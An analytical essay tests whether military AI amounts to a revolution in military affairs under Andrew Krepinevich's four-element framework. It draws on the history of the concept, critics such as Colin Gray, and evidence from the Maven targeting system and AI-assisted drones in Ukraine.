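# Krepinevich's pattern of military revolutions as a test of whether AI is one

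## Krepinevich's definition, his ten cases and his verdict on the Gulf War

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in how armed forces fight so large that older methods become obsolete. Common examples are the siege cannon that ended the age of the castle, the German tank and aircraft campaigns of 1939 and 1940, and the nuclear missile. In *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay for the American magazine The National Interest, Andrew Krepinevich (1994) counted as many as ten RMAs in the West since the fourteenth century. He called them "military revolutions" and argued that each one needed new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and new organisations. Analysts now use those four elements as a checklist for deciding whether artificial intelligence is producing another RMA. How far to trust the checklist depends on how Krepinevich built it and on what happened when he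 applied it to the Gulf War of 1991.

### Where the idea came from

Krepinevich served in the US Army for 21 years and worked in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition, according to the Hudson Institute's *Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr*. He was still assistant to that office's director in March 1993, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Historical Archives* (1993). In 1995 he founded the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank. The essay appeared between these two jobs and reworks an assessment he wrote for the Pentagon in 1992.

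The idea behind that assessment was Soviet. In the 1970s the United States was developing guided weapons, radars that could follow vehicles far behind the front, and computers to connect them, but Soviet officers did most of the thinking about where this would lead. FitzGerald (1987), in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, traced their interest to the Soviet leadership's conclusion, by the late 1970s, that nuclear war was too destructive to serve any policy. Soviet planners therefore sought decisive results from conventional weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, led this effort. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* quotes his 1984 prediction that the new weapons would raise the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude" (tenfold or more). Soviet writers used the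 term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for sensors, communications and precision weapons linked so that a force can find and hit targets quickly at long range.

Andrew Marshall, the director of the Office of Net Assessment, had been following these writings since the 1970s. In a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published version of the 1992 assessment, Marshall recalled that the Soviets seemed very worried about reconnaissance-strike complexes, so his office thought it useful to invest in more of them to worry the Soviets further. He did not ask Krepinevich to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right until around the end of 1990. The two men met again on 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg.

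After panels of experts had argued over the question, Krepinevich concluded that the theorists were right and that the change had only begun. Marshall sent the assessment to the Secretary of Defense in July 1992. In his covering memo, included in the declassified copy of the Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), he credited the Russians with the term "military-technical revolution". The office later switched to "revolution in military affairs", also a Soviet phrase, because too many readers took the first term to mean that the revolution consisted of technology. Fitzsimonds and van Tol (1994), two naval officers on Marshall's staff, gave the same reason for the switch. Marshall pressed the point himself in a memo of August 1993, writing that the most important task for the next few years was a more active search for changes in doctrine, concepts and organisation.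 Lawrence (2025) reproduces the memo in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*.

### Four elements and a large gain

By Krepinevich's 1994 definition, a military revolution occurs when armed forces put new technologies "into a significant number of military systems", work out new ways of fighting with them and reorganise to suit, and when these changes together transform "the character and conduct of conflict". The resulting increase in those forces' military effectiveness and combat potential is "often an order of magnitude or greater". A military revolution requires all four elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation.

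The aircraft carrier, as Krepinevich described its development between the world wars, shows what each element means.

The technological change was the improvement in aircraft. Systems development means turning a technology into equipment that a force can fight with, in this case the carrier and its planes. Operational innovation means developing an operational concept, a military's worked-out idea of how its forces will fight together to win. American naval officers expected a war across the whole Pacific, wanted carriers for attack, and judged a carrier by how many sorties it could launch. The organisational adaptation was the carrier task force, a new kind of formation built around the carrier.

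Britain also had carriers and aircraft. But the Royal Navy valued its carriers mainly for giving battleships early warning, and the planes belonged to the Royal Air Force, which made them "tenants" on another service's ships. British carriers played a relatively minor part in the Second World War. Krepinevich attributes this partly to organisation and partly to geography, since the British thought of their island as a huge aircraft carrier moored off the Continent and so felt less need for carriers at sea.

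The definition requires all four elements, so an analyst can rule out a candidate fairly quickly by showing that one is missing. Confirming a candidate takes more evidence, because there must also be a fundamental change in the conduct of war and a large gain in effectiveness. An army can reorganise itself around a new weapon without achieving either.

The size of the gain is the least precise part of the definition. Ogarkov used "order of magnitude" for the destructive potential of weapons, which one can at least try to calculate. Krepinevich uses it for military effectiveness, meaning how well a force achieves its aims in war rather than how much it fires or how many targets it hits. He gives no unit for effectiveness and no figure for any of his ten cases. He also says "often", so a smaller gain could qualify. It seems best to read "order of magnitude" as an indication of scale rather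 than a threshold that anyone could check.

### The ten cases

The table sets out what the essay in The National Interest names for each case. A blank cell means that Krepinevich names nothing specific.

| Revolution | Period | Technology | New way of operating | New organisation | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | First half of the 14th century | Six-foot yew longbow | Archers fighting alongside dismounted men-at-arms | | England, the Swiss, Flanders |
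| Artillery | From the 1420s | Longer gun barrels, cheaper iron, "corned" (grained) gunpowder | Bombardment of walls in place of starving a city out; defenders forced into the open field | Artillery siege trains | Richer states, notably France and Spain |
| Sail and Shot | 1490s to about 1650 | Heavy cannon on sailing ships | Sinking ships by gunfire in place of boarding them | | The large Western navies |
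| Fortress | 16th century | Low, thick walls with bastions (the *trace italienne*) | Static defence able to hold out for months or years | | Defenders who could afford the walls |
| Gunpowder | 1550s to the Thirty Years' War | Muskets able to pierce plate armour at 100 metres | Long lines of musketeers, one rank firing while others reload | The Swedish system of pike, musket, cavalry and fast-firing artillery | The Dutch, Sweden, later Prussia |
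| Napoleonic | Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Standardised cannon at half the weight | Separate columns that march apart and concentrate quickly | Mass conscription, the self-sufficient division, a staff system | France |
| Land Warfare | Mid-19th century, maturing by 1914 | Railways, telegraph, rifled muskets and artillery | Rapid massing of troops by rail; entrenchment | | |
| Naval | Mid-19th century to the early 20th | Metal hulls, steam and turbine engines, long-range rifled guns, submarines | Submarine blockade and anti-submarine warfare | | Britain, after an early French lead |
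| Interwar | 1918 to 1939 | Better engines and aircraft, radio, radar | Blitzkrieg, carrier aviation, amphibious landings, strategic bombing | Panzer division, carrier battlegroup, long-range bomber force | Germany on land; the United States and Japan at sea |
| Nuclear | Mid-20th century | Nuclear warheads on ballistic missiles | Deterrence | US nuclear submarine force, Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces | The United States and the Soviet Union |

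The pace varies enormously. Europeans had a recipe for gunpowder in 1267 and cannon on the battlefield some sixty years later, yet almost another century went by before guns began to decide sieges. The change from wooden sailing ships to steel dreadnoughts took about fifty years, and the nuclear case about fifteen. Nor do the gains always last. The new fortresses took back much of what artillery had won from the defence, until Napoleonic armies grew large enough to surround a fortress and march on past it. (Krepinevich draws seven lessons from the record, mostly about how states compete while a revolution is under way.)

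Five of the ten rows have no entry under organisation, although Krepinevich's definition requires organisational adaptation. The evidence may exist and a magazine essay may have had no room for it; navies, for instance, can hardly have gone from oars to sail without reorganising somehow. But in the essay as it stands, Krepinevich demonstrates the full pattern in only half of his cases. The Land Warfare row is also odd, because war changed for everyone but for years no army clearly became more effective. Both sides in the American Civil War quickly put railways and the telegraph to use, but both kept sending men in Napoleonic formations against rifled muskets, with dreadful losses at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg, before they learned to dig in.

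### France, 1940

The German defeat of France is the case that fits best. By Krepinevich's account, the British and French armoured forces of 1940 were roughly equal to the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios, so technology and systems can't explain why one side lost. The Germans also had an operational concept for using tanks, aircraft and radios together, and an organisation to carry it out, the panzer division. Germany conquered France in six weeks. Fitzsimonds and van Tol likewise credit the victory to a new use of systems "common to both sides", and note that the French premier telephoned Churchill five days into the offensive to say "We are beaten".

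Britain led the world in tank warfare in 1918, and British writers such as J.F.C. Fuller had worked out bold ideas for its future. Krepinevich concluded that Britain had the technology, the systems and the concepts, but failed to create a blitzkrieg force because it could not change its organisation. He also allows for differences in strategy. After the slaughter of the First World War, Britain hoped to avoid sending a large army to the Continent, an option Germany didn't have. The Treaty of Versailles stripped the German army of tanks and planes, so its officers had no old equipment to defend and plenty of time to think.

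Later historical work strongly supports half of this account. *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, rates nearly all German armour as inferior to the Allies', according to HistoryNet's review. *Germany's new form of war* agrees that the Germans had fewer tanks and worse ones. If so, the case for concept and organisation is stronger than Krepinevich made it. Frieser attributes the difference to command. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French took two or three days, and the German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators.

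The other half, Krepinevich's claim that the German military had "identified" the right concept in the interwar years, is more doubtful. Frieser denies that the Germans planned a blitzkrieg. In his account, most of their staff officers expected another long war of attrition, the thrust through the Ardennes was a desperate gamble, and "blitzkrieg" became an explanation only after the victory had astonished everyone, including the victors. The reviewer isn't fully persuaded, and remarks that the campaign Frieser describes still sounds a lot like blitzkrieg. A fair compromise might be that the German army had built the organisation and habits of command well beforehand, but learned how much they could do only during the campaign. Both elements would then have been present in May 1940, but nobody, including German officers, could have confidently identified them in 1939.

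### The Gulf War and the "early 1920s"

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait quickly and with few losses. Many observers concluded that a military revolution had taken place, but Krepinevich disagreed. In the National Interest essay he granted that the coalition had used new technologies and systems, but he found no dramatic change in American doctrine and no major new force structures or organisations, so two of his four elements were missing. To show how little practice had changed, he pointed out that American aircraft had dropped some nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia during the Linebacker operations of 1972, about as many as in the whole Gulf War.

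The bomb count is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the weapon had first been used in war nearly twenty years earlier, but two air forces can drop the same number of bombs according to quite different ideas. Krepinevich's findings from 1992 are stronger evidence. American forces in the Gulf had needed almost six months to connect their systems well enough to realise a fraction of their potential. Commanders had been overwhelmed with information they didn't need, while others went without information they did need. He summed this up as "state-of-the-art information systems harnessed to antiquated military organizations". His verdict on organisation was the same in the later essay, but his verdict on operational concepts was harsher there than in 1992, when he had written that the revolution in operations seemed to have arrived "at least in part".

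Neither text treated success as proof of a military revolution. An army can win overwhelmingly because its enemy is weak, and Krepinevich noted that the Iraqis had neglected many simple steps that would have made the American task harder.

His answer was therefore "not yet", and he compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917. The British attacked there with nearly five hundred tanks, used tanks and aircraft together in large numbers for the first time, and tried to coordinate everything by wireless. They broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but their own senior commanders were surprised by the success and had no plan for exploiting the gap. Tanks broke down, aircraft could carry few bombs, and the wireless sets were short-ranged and unreliable. Cambrai anticipated the armoured warfare of 1940, but the systems were immature and the concept and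 organisation did not yet exist. Krepinevich considered the Gulf War a similar "precursor war" and suggested that the United States might be in the "early 1920s" of its revolution.

This comparison assumes that a revolution would follow the Gulf War. Cambrai counts as a precursor because the fall of France came after it, in 1940, and in 1994 nobody knew whether anything similar would follow the Gulf War. Krepinevich nonetheless stated flatly that a revolution was under way. Marshall was more careful, and in a May 1994 memo, reprinted in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he called the prospective revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one. The 1992 assessment had at least specified that confirmation would be an event that made the change plain to everybody, like the fall of France, the Battle of Britain or the Battle of the Coral Sea.

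Something like that may have come with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a later history of guided weapons, CSBA treated the invasion as a contest between an old way of fighting and a new one, in which Iraqi armoured forces were little more than a list of targets. CSBA conceded that the long-range duels Marshall had imagined between rival reconnaissance-strike complexes had not happened, because only the United States had been able to afford such a complex and its enemies had turned to insurgency or the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

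### Revolution or evolution

On this account, the revolution was still in its "early 1920s" after two decades of laser-guided bombs. An obvious objection is that changes that take ten, twenty or fifty years are too slow to be called revolutions. Lawrence, a military historian, says he has always believed in an "Evolution in Military Affairs" instead.

Krepinevich anticipated the complaint. He accepted that the shift from one kind of warfare to another is usually slow, but argued that people come to recognise "over some relatively brief period" that the character of conflict has changed and that doctrine and organisation must change with it. Just as water cools gradually but turns to ice only at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, small advances accumulate until, at some critical point, the accepted ways of defining and measuring military effectiveness stop working.

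*The Times* of London gave a good example in 1862, in a passage that Fitzsimonds and van Tol quote. Steam engines and iron armour had been entering navies for years, but when the American ironclad *Monitor* appeared, the newspaper announced that Britain had gone from 149 first-class warships to two. No British ship had sunk, but the definition of a first-class warship had changed almost at once.

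This is a decent reply to the complaint, but it was a new one. In 1992 Krepinevich had written that what was revolutionary was the "magnitude of the change itself", and Fitzsimonds and van Tol still said much the same in 1994. Magnitude and recognition can give different answers, because people may be late to recognize a change in what forces can do, or mistaken about it. The French army had watched the German campaign in Poland in 1939 and remained, in Krepinevich's words, "fatally, resistant to innovation". It would be strange to say that no revolution had happened until the French noticed. The sensible reading is probably that a revolution consists of the gain in effectiveness and is dated by when people recognized it.

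Even on that reading, the comparison with water overlooks the lack of any equivalent to a thermometer for military effectiveness during a long peace. Fitzsimonds and van Tol observe that success in combat is the only objective measure of relative effectiveness. They doubt that many observers in 1939 could have guessed how far the British and French had fallen behind.

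## What historians and strategists dispute, and how it changes the test

Most of Krepinevich's critics accept that warfare sometimes changes sharply. They disagree with him, and with each other, about how often this has happened, whether "revolution" is the right word, what his ten cases can prove, and how much such changes affect who wins. His essay came out before nearly all of this criticism, but it contains material for answering most of it. Some of the objections improve the test more than they weaken it.

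### Two sizes of revolution

In 2001 the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray edited *The Dynamics of Military Revolution*, which separates RMAs from a much larger kind of change that they called a "military revolution". Krepinevich had already used that phrase for an RMA, so "society-wide military revolution" is a clearer name. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, the strategist Colin Gray (2006) explains the difference as one of choice. States pursue RMAs on purpose, to find better ways of destroying their opponents. A society-wide military revolution remakes politics and society along with armies, and states have to cope with a change that nobody foresees or controls.

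Krepinevich's list includes events of both sizes. Germany chose to build its panzer divisions, but Napoleon's mass conscription depended on the French Revolution, which no French general chose. Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study for the US Army War College, similarly distinguish "minor" from "major" revolutions. They add that a country could safely skip some of the minor ones, and many never built panzer armies or amphibious forces, but every country that wanted to remain a serious power had to adopt some kind of mass army backed by industrial production.

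Knox and Murray counted five society-wide military revolutions. The defence analyst F. G. Hoffman extended the list in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), and Murray revised it in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* (2021).

| | Knox and Murray, 2001 | Hoffman, 2017–18 | Murray, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The modern state and its military institutions, 17th century | The European state system that followed the Peace of Westphalia (1648) | The nation state, 15th to 18th centuries |
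| 2 | The French Revolution | The French Revolution | The French Revolution |
| 3 | The Industrial Revolution | The Industrial Revolution | The Industrial Revolution |
| 4 | The First World War, which combined the previous three | The two world wars | The French and Industrial Revolutions combined, from the American Civil War to 1945 |
| 5 | Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | Nuclear weapons and missiles | Science, information technology and communications, from the 1940s to the present |
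| 6 | | The information revolution | |
| 7 | | Autonomy | |

So one can ask whether AI is producing an RMA, which is what Krepinevich's four elements test, or whether it is part of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Hoffman answers yes to the larger question. By "autonomy" he means AI, especially machine learning, combined with unmanned vehicles and weapons. He expected leaders to lose some political control, because very fast attacks would force them to delegate the response. He also expected governments to start wars more readily and sustain them for longer once robots were taking the losses, and the public to feel less connected to its armed forces. These effects are at least the right sort, since they concern the state and society as well as the battlefield. But they were predictions, and Hoffman thought deep-learning AI was still a decade or more away, an estimate that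 was soon out of date. It is also odd to announce a society-wide military revolution in advance when Knox and Murray describe such revolutions as unforeseeable. On the smaller question he was franker about the gaps, noting that little work had addressed operational concepts or organisational reform for the new systems.

In Murray's 2021 version, the world is still in the middle of the fifth revolution, which began with the computers, radar, codebreaking and nuclear weapons of the 1940s, and the Gulf War was one of a series of RMAs within it. He doesn't discuss AI, but on his scheme it would presumably be another RMA in the series, not a revolution of its own. This scheme has the advantage of not requiring a forecast, but its weakness is that almost any technology that uses computers will fit.

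John Morris, an army officer and historian writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, groups Knox and Murray's five revolutions into two long "paradigms", divided at the First World War, and suspects that a third may be close. Most of his evidence is political: the challenge from China and Russia, the growing power of armed groups and billionaires, and populations that smartphones have made harder to govern. He brings in AI near the end, as a technology that may soon fully automate some weapons. He declines to say whether these changes amount to an RMA, a society-wide military revolution or a new paradigm.

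In Krepinevich's defence, his question was the more useful one for a defence ministry, which can create a panzer division but can't bring about an Industrial Revolution. Still, anyone judging AI should say which question they are answering, because the two need different evidence. The evidence for an RMA is in how forces fight and how much better they do, while the evidence for a society-wide military revolution is in how states raise money, recruit, govern and produce. The spread of AI through offices and schools is therefore very weak evidence of an RMA, and a disappointing drone offensive would be equally weak evidence that society isn't being remade.

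### One revolution, several, or none

Historians debated military revolutions long before the Pentagon did. Michael Roberts began the debate with a lecture, published in 1956, that proposed a single military revolution between 1560 and 1660, centred on the reforms of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus. Geoffrey Parker later extended the period to 1500–1800 and used the revolution to help explain the rise of the West.

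Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, objected that the most dramatic changes had come earlier. Until the early fourteenth century, the dominant armies of Europe consisted mainly of aristocrats who owed service for their land, fought on horseback with lance and sword, and preferred capturing an enemy to killing him. The armies that conquered Europe's first overseas empires consisted mainly of paid commoners who fought on foot, relied more on missiles than on shock, and fought to kill. Rogers called this change the Infantry Revolution and found that it was well under way by the middle of the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453) and complete by its end. An Artillery Revolution followed before the war ended, then a revolution in fortification, and only then the changes in military administration that Roberts had described.

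Rogers took his model from the biological theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. He argued that European warfare had developed in the same way, with each revolution an attempt to reverse an imbalance that the previous one had created. Leonard later applied the theory to RMAs in *Inevitable Evolutions*, a US Army monograph. Krepinevich cited Rogers on the longbow and the low cost of infantry, and used Rogers's names for his own first two cases.

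Historians who believe in RMAs disagree about these early cases. Murray rates the longbow as the deadliest weapon a man had yet carried, but does not count it as an RMA. An archer had to train from childhood to draw a 150-pound bow, so the French failed when they tried to copy the English. Murray counts gunpowder artillery as the first RMA because anyone could copy it and each generation of gunners could improve on the last. AI would pass this test easily. Jeremy Black, whom Gray quotes, is more sceptical about the whole exercise. He wrote in 1995 that there were no agreed criteria for measuring military change or recognising a revolution, and later that the search for revolutions was unhelpful because military realities depend so much on previous experience.

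The same disagreement now extends to current wars. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) argued that the war showed evolutionary change. He expected armies to keep updating their doctrine and equipment, as they always had. Believers in a revolution demand much more drastic change, and he argued that the evidence for it from the fighting was weaker than they supposed.

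Rogers's model is probably the best reply to the continuity argument, because it predicts long stretches of steady improvement between bursts of rapid change. It is also more demanding than Krepinevich's comparison with freezing water, since an analyst must describe the old balance and say what upset it. For AI, the analyst would have to establish how quickly guided weapons, sensors and command systems were already improving, then look for a break in that trend. A drone that outperforms the artillery of 1990 does not show such a break if weapons without AI were on course to do the same.

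It also means expecting a reversal. Machiavelli, impressed by what French guns had done in Italy at the end of the fifteenth century, wrote that artillery could destroy any wall in a few days. By 1515 builders had built a fortress at Civitavecchia with low, angled bastions that could withstand it. Between 1529 and 1572, according to figures Murray quotes, the Low Countries acquired about 43 kilometres of modern defences. Machiavelli described the guns accurately but was wrong about the future because he was writing in the middle of a burst. Someone assessing AI-guided drones today could easily make the same mistake.

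Krepinevich's pattern may stop applying. Metz and Kievit expected future revolutions in military affairs to follow each other so closely that military affairs would appear to be in "permanent revolution". If AI systems keep improving every few months, there may be no quiet period to use as a baseline. It would then make more sense to measure the rate of change than to argue about whether a revolution has begun.

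### What the ten cases can prove

Krepinevich studied only changes that he already considered revolutions, a problem that is harder to spot than his unmeasured gains and missing organisations. His cases therefore can't show how often the four elements lead to a revolution. To find that out, one would also need cases where the elements seemed to be coming together and little happened.

Biddle began such a list in 2004. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, he gave six inventions whose effect on war people at the time had overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. All but dynamite also appear in Krepinevich's essay as parts of genuine revolutions. The two lists are compatible, because people can expect too much even of an important weapon. But given this overlap, knowing that a technology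 was part of a famous revolution tells us little about how far it changed war by itself, or how soon.

The choice of cases matters less than it might seem for the claim that each element is necessary, because testing that claim only requires checking whether any of the successes lacked one. Krepinevich also includes failures of a kind, such as Britain's carriers and tanks, since he compares winners and losers within his cases. These comparisons are the best evidence in the essay because they hold technology roughly constant. But he can't show from ten successes how likely a revolution becomes once all four elements are in place.

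A military revolution may not need all four of Krepinevich's elements. Metz and Kievit credit the Assyrians with one that involved no new technology. Many ancient societies had iron weapons and compound bows, and the Assyrian advantage came from using archers, spearmen and charioteers together. If that was a military revolution, then the four elements describe the period since the fourteenth century rather than military revolutions in general. This matters less for AI than for other candidates, because new technology is the one element that nobody disputes in AI's case.

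Krepinevich also makes a factual error. He writes that the "death knell" for the galley sounded clearly at the battle of Preveza, where Venetian galleasses (large galleys with heavy guns) won an overwhelming victory over the Turks, but the Ottoman fleet won that battle, in 1538. His next example, the Christian victory at Lepanto in 1571, is correct and still supports his Sail and Shot case. Without Preveza, though, his evidence starts a generation later, and Murray writes that galleys dominated the Mediterranean throughout the sixteenth century.

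Gray objects to the logic of Krepinevich's definition, which requires a dramatic gain in effectiveness. Under that definition, a way of fighting that fails in battle was never a revolution, however new it was. We can then be sure of a revolution only after it has succeeded in war, and perhaps not even then, because victories have many causes. The German infantry tactics of March 1918 were fairly new, but they also benefited from an incompetent British defence and thick fog. The French high command likewise contributed a great deal to Germany's success in 1940.

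Metz and Kievit add that effectiveness is always relative to an opponent. "Ten times more effective" therefore has no meaning unless the opponent is specified. British troops with rifled muskets had a decisive advantage over the poorly armed peoples they usually fought in the Victorian period. Against a European army with the same rifles, their training and discipline counted for less than before, because the enemy could hit them from much further away. In the American Civil War, rifles made infantry stronger against cavalry and artillery, but infantry could not decisively defeat infantry with the same weapons.

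An analyst can fix much of this by being more specific than Krepinevich was. Instead of asking whether AI has made an army ten times as effective, the analyst could measure how long it takes to find and destroy a vehicle when the enemy is jamming communications, and compare that with how long it took before. In a 1999 study for the research organisation RAND, Richard Hundley proposed a similarly specific test, in which an RMA makes a core competency of a dominant power obsolete or irrelevant, creates a new one, or does both. Gray thought this too restrictive and open to argument, but an analyst can at least name the competency and check whether it has become obsolete or irrelevant. Comparing AI with dynamite and the torpedo, as well as with the panzer division, would also help.

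### Opponents, politics and drones

Even if AI passes all these tests, it might still decide very little. Gray warned of this in *The Changing Nature of Warfare?* (1996), at the height of the first enthusiasm for RMAs. Wirtz examined how well his warnings had held up in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (2025).

Gray had argued that opponents would learn to counter whatever had last succeeded, and that the technology would spread, especially because so much of it came from commercial firms. Forces that relied on information would be vulnerable to losing it. He expected the new systems mostly to help existing forces rather than replace them. He distrusted forecasts that simply extended present trends, and he distrusted historical analogies, including his own. Above all, he thought people in the debate had concentrated on technology and forgotten that war is political. American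 planners seemed to him to be preparing to refight the Gulf War more effectively, when many observers expected the next conflicts to involve insurgents and terrorists.

Wirtz finds most of this prescient. The United States did get its reconnaissance-strike complex, but after September 2001 it used much of the complex to hunt individual terrorists and small groups with drones, which nobody had predicted in the mid-1990s. Rising costs, the spread of technology, and enemies with religious or ideological motives all limited what it could achieve. Other countries adopted the same technologies differently, according to their strategic cultures and problems. Wirtz also says that Gray's reservations were mostly familiar observations from military history. That seems right, and it is a limitation as well as a strength. Opponents eventually adapt to every weapon, so a warning that they will adapt is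 hard to get wrong, but it is less useful than an estimate of how long they will take.

Krepinevich had a good answer to that question. He agreed that monopolies on a new way of fighting are "fleeting", but insisted they are "real and often decisive in war". France would no doubt have adapted to the panzer division given time, but Germany defeated it in six weeks. Metz and Kievit likewise thought that a leading power's advantage is greatest just after its breakthrough, before others respond, and they worried that this would tempt that power to attack early.

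Gray replies that whoever wins the last battle wins the war. He considered the German armies of the two world wars the finest of the twentieth century, but both lost. He also thought that understanding Hitler mattered more in the 1930s than understanding the panzer division, because Hitler was set on war whatever methods his army had. Murray makes a similar point about the United States, whose opponents in Afghanistan outlasted it despite its superb equipment. *Why RMAs Still Matter*, published by The Strategy Bridge, quotes Knox and Murray as saying that RMAs are no "substitute for strategy".

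I don't think these positions really conflict.

Krepinevich was describing how forces fight, and Gray was describing who gets what they want from a war. People who say that AI is "revolutionising war" often conflate the two. It is safer to make three separate claims, each with its own evidence: that AI improves performance at some task, that the improvement lasts once a capable enemy has had time to respond, and that it helps a state achieve its political aims. They should also say what kind of war they mean, because a system that is excellent at finding tanks may be of little use against an insurgency.

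Wirtz regards the drones used in the war in Ukraine as the next phase of the RMA that the Soviet theorists identified, made possible by smaller components and cheaper computing. He thinks it is too early to judge how effective they are in general, and he can imagine a well-equipped force of tanks, infantry and artillery with good countermeasures pushing straight through them.

If he is right about the continuity, then much of what looks like an AI revolution may be a later stage of the one that Krepinevich said in 1994 was in its "early 1920s". The operational concept is probably the best way to tell. AI that makes reconnaissance-strike faster, or cuts its price to a tenth, could matter enormously and still be completing the old revolution. A new RMA would require a different idea of how to win. Wirtz mentions one candidate, in which drones fight other drones for command of the space they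 operate in, so that their side can use it and deny it to the enemy.

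## Applying the four elements to military AI

Owen Daniels, then a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won a prize named after Andrew Marshall for testing AI against Krepinevich's four elements. In a short version of the argument, *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022), he found that the technology was advancing quickly but unevenly, that systems were immature, and that neither the United States nor China had developed much new doctrine or organisation. He concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape warfare in the near term. The article appeared three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so his findings need rechecking. It also helps to ask whether AI caused each change since then, because armies have been reorganising around drones, most of which still have a human pilot.

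### Technology

Almost any new device counts as technological change, so a useful test of this element has to be stricter. To pass, AI should keep working in bad weather, against camouflage and against an enemy trying to fool it. Daniels saw rapid advances in language, computer vision and decision support, but the systems were brittle outside their training conditions and performed poorly when conditions changed.

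The technology is now far better. The biggest addition is the large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which lets intelligence analysts ask questions in ordinary English. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an unnamed American official who credited these models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

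Accuracy is less impressive. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the main American targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically. But Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in the same article, complained that automatic targeting still finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

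AI therefore meets the element of technological change, but only partly meets the stricter standard. The Pentagon may not know how far AI meets that standard, since Kuntz (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that it lacked the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be in war.

### Systems

Krepinevich's definition requires the technology to be in a significant number of military systems. In 2022 Daniels found that progress was "broader than it is deep" and that the best-known American programmes were still at an early stage.

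The Maven Smart System is the clearest change since then. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video, and its main builder is the software company Palantir. According to CSIS, the software puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A person checks the target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later.

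The best measurement of what Maven adds comes from exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about twenty staff instead of more than two thousand. This hundredfold saving in labour is easily an "order of magnitude", but it is a saving in the work of choosing targets, not a gain in military effectiveness.

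Maven was also vulnerable because all its language functions ran on Claude, Anthropic's model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its vendors to remove the model from their Pentagon work. A senior official admitted that he could not easily replace Claude.

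Pilots steer most drones in the Ukraine war remotely, using a video feed, so it is easy to overstate AI's role there. AI is usually used at the end of the flight. According to Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained operators, so one person often guides several drones towards the battle and identifies targets, and AI takes over for the final attack. AI also takes over when jamming cuts the radio link. Russia is also working on drones that need less human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, with an onboard computer meant to find and select targets by itself.

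AI itself therefore lets each operator fly more drones and lets more of those drones hit their targets under jamming. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Arquilla says that AI drones have helped hold Russian troops to a slower daily advance than the British managed on the Somme. They probably have helped, but so have mines, artillery and a much larger number of drones with human pilots.

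Systems development is a pass for the United States and Ukraine, though a recent one.

### Operational concepts

Operational innovation requires a concept for winning that a force could not carry out without AI. Using AI to speed up existing methods is not enough. Daniels found that American concepts still relied on long-range fires, manoeuvre and information dominance, with AI as an aid.

American ideas about how to fight have changed less than the software. Arquilla credits the US Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on AI with warning that bad data could lead to bad decisions, but he found that it contained very little about how to fight. A more promising candidate is the 72-hour cycle that American commanders have used for decades to plan each day's flights. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* proposes using AI to revisit it. An air force that could replan everything in an hour might well fight differently,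 but this is still a proposal.

China has produced more theory. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read all roughly 370 articles on military theory that the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023. He found that 132 of them, about 36 per cent, mentioned intelligentization, the PLA's term for a future form of warfare organised around AI. Forty articles discussed using AI for command decisions and 27 discussed unmanned weapons.

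Some of these ideas would pass the test if anyone carried them out. One article proposed that a weaker navy could challenge a stronger one by using autonomous craft to control the deep sea and then attack surface fleets from below. Other writers expected AI to advise commanders at first and then, in phases, to take over the whole process from planning to combat. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, also found that the writers knew the risks, including poor data, enemy deception and weapons that escape control.

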